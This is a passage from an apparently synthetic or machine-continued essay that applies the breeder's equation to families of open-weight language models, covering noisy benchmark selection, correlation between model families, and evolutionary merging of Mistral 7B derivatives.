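S is also smaller when scores differ less. If scores follow a bell curve, the best tenth average about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, which is 17.5 points if the standard deviation is 10 and 1.75 points if it is 1. If the scores of two members of a family have a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation within the family is √(1 − ρ) times that of the whole population, or 71% of it at ρ = 0.5 and 32% at ρ = 0.9.

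Noisy benchmarks weaken selection further. If the models in a family differ in true ability by a standard deviation of 1 point, and the benchmark adds noise with a standard deviation of 2 points, the scores have a variance of 5, and only a fifth of that comes from true ability. The top tenth would score 3.9 points above the family average, but their children would inherit a lead of only 0.8 points. A developer who picks the highest-scoring fine-tune as a parent may therefore gain much less than that model's lead on the leaderboard.

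No one appears to have published estimates of heritability for the behaviour of open-weight models. For models with one parent, a simple estimate would be the slope of the children's scores against their parents' scores within a single family. Researchers would have to test the models themselves, since most uploads have no comparable benchmark scores.

The breeder's equation also leaves out deliberate change. Developers can improve every member of a family by training them all on the same useful data, and the directed drift described earlier suggests that they often change derivatives in the same direction. A family with little variation can therefore still improve through training rather than through selection among existing models.

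Most recorded families are also shallow, so the effects of selection have few generations to accumulate. Selection among base models is easier to see. The move from Llama to Qwen replaced one set of ancestors with another within about two years. That is a far larger change than selection among the fine-tunes of either could easily have made.

### New base models and evolutionary merging

A new base model can change traits that its competitors' derivatives all share, such as the tokenizer, architecture and pretraining knowledge. How much behavioural variety it adds depends on the correlation between families. In the worked example, a sixth family of 200 models would raise the effective number of independent models from about 10 to 12 if the families were unrelated. With a correlation of 0.3 between families, it would rise only from 2.9 to 3.0. Developers who want more variety therefore need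 base models that make different mistakes, which may require different data and methods as well as new random weights.

Such differences can be useful in training. Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on answers from weaker ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. The stronger model gained more when the two had made different mistakes. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the gap in accuracy, so part of the benefit seems to come from the difference itself.

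Creating variation by merging takes much less computation. *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (2024), from the Tokyo company Sakana AI, describes a search modelled on natural selection that proposed many merging recipes, tested the resulting models, and used the best recipes to generate new ones. The search could change both how much each parent contributed to the weights and the order in which layers from different parents processed a text. Combining a Japanese language model with two mathematics models produced a model that solved mathematics problems in Japanese better than any of its parents.

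The merged model has a useful new combination of skills that none of its parents had. But all three parents, Shisa-gamma-7B, WizardMath-7B and Abel-7B, descend from Mistral 7B, so the merge only recombined differences that arose within one family. Most merges are limited in the same way to models with a common ancestor, because averaging the weights of separately pretrained models usually fails when their hidden units are in different orders.

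Repeated averaging can reduce variation. If two parents have independent changes with the same variance, their average has half that variance, and after five such rounds only 1/32, or about 3%, remains. Biologists raised the same objection to early theories that offspring blend their parents' traits. Methods that keep some changes whole, such as TIES or taking entire layers from one parent, should lose less variation, and fine-tuning between rounds can add new differences. But any weakness that every Mistral derivative shares will remain after a merge unless the new combination or later training corrects it.
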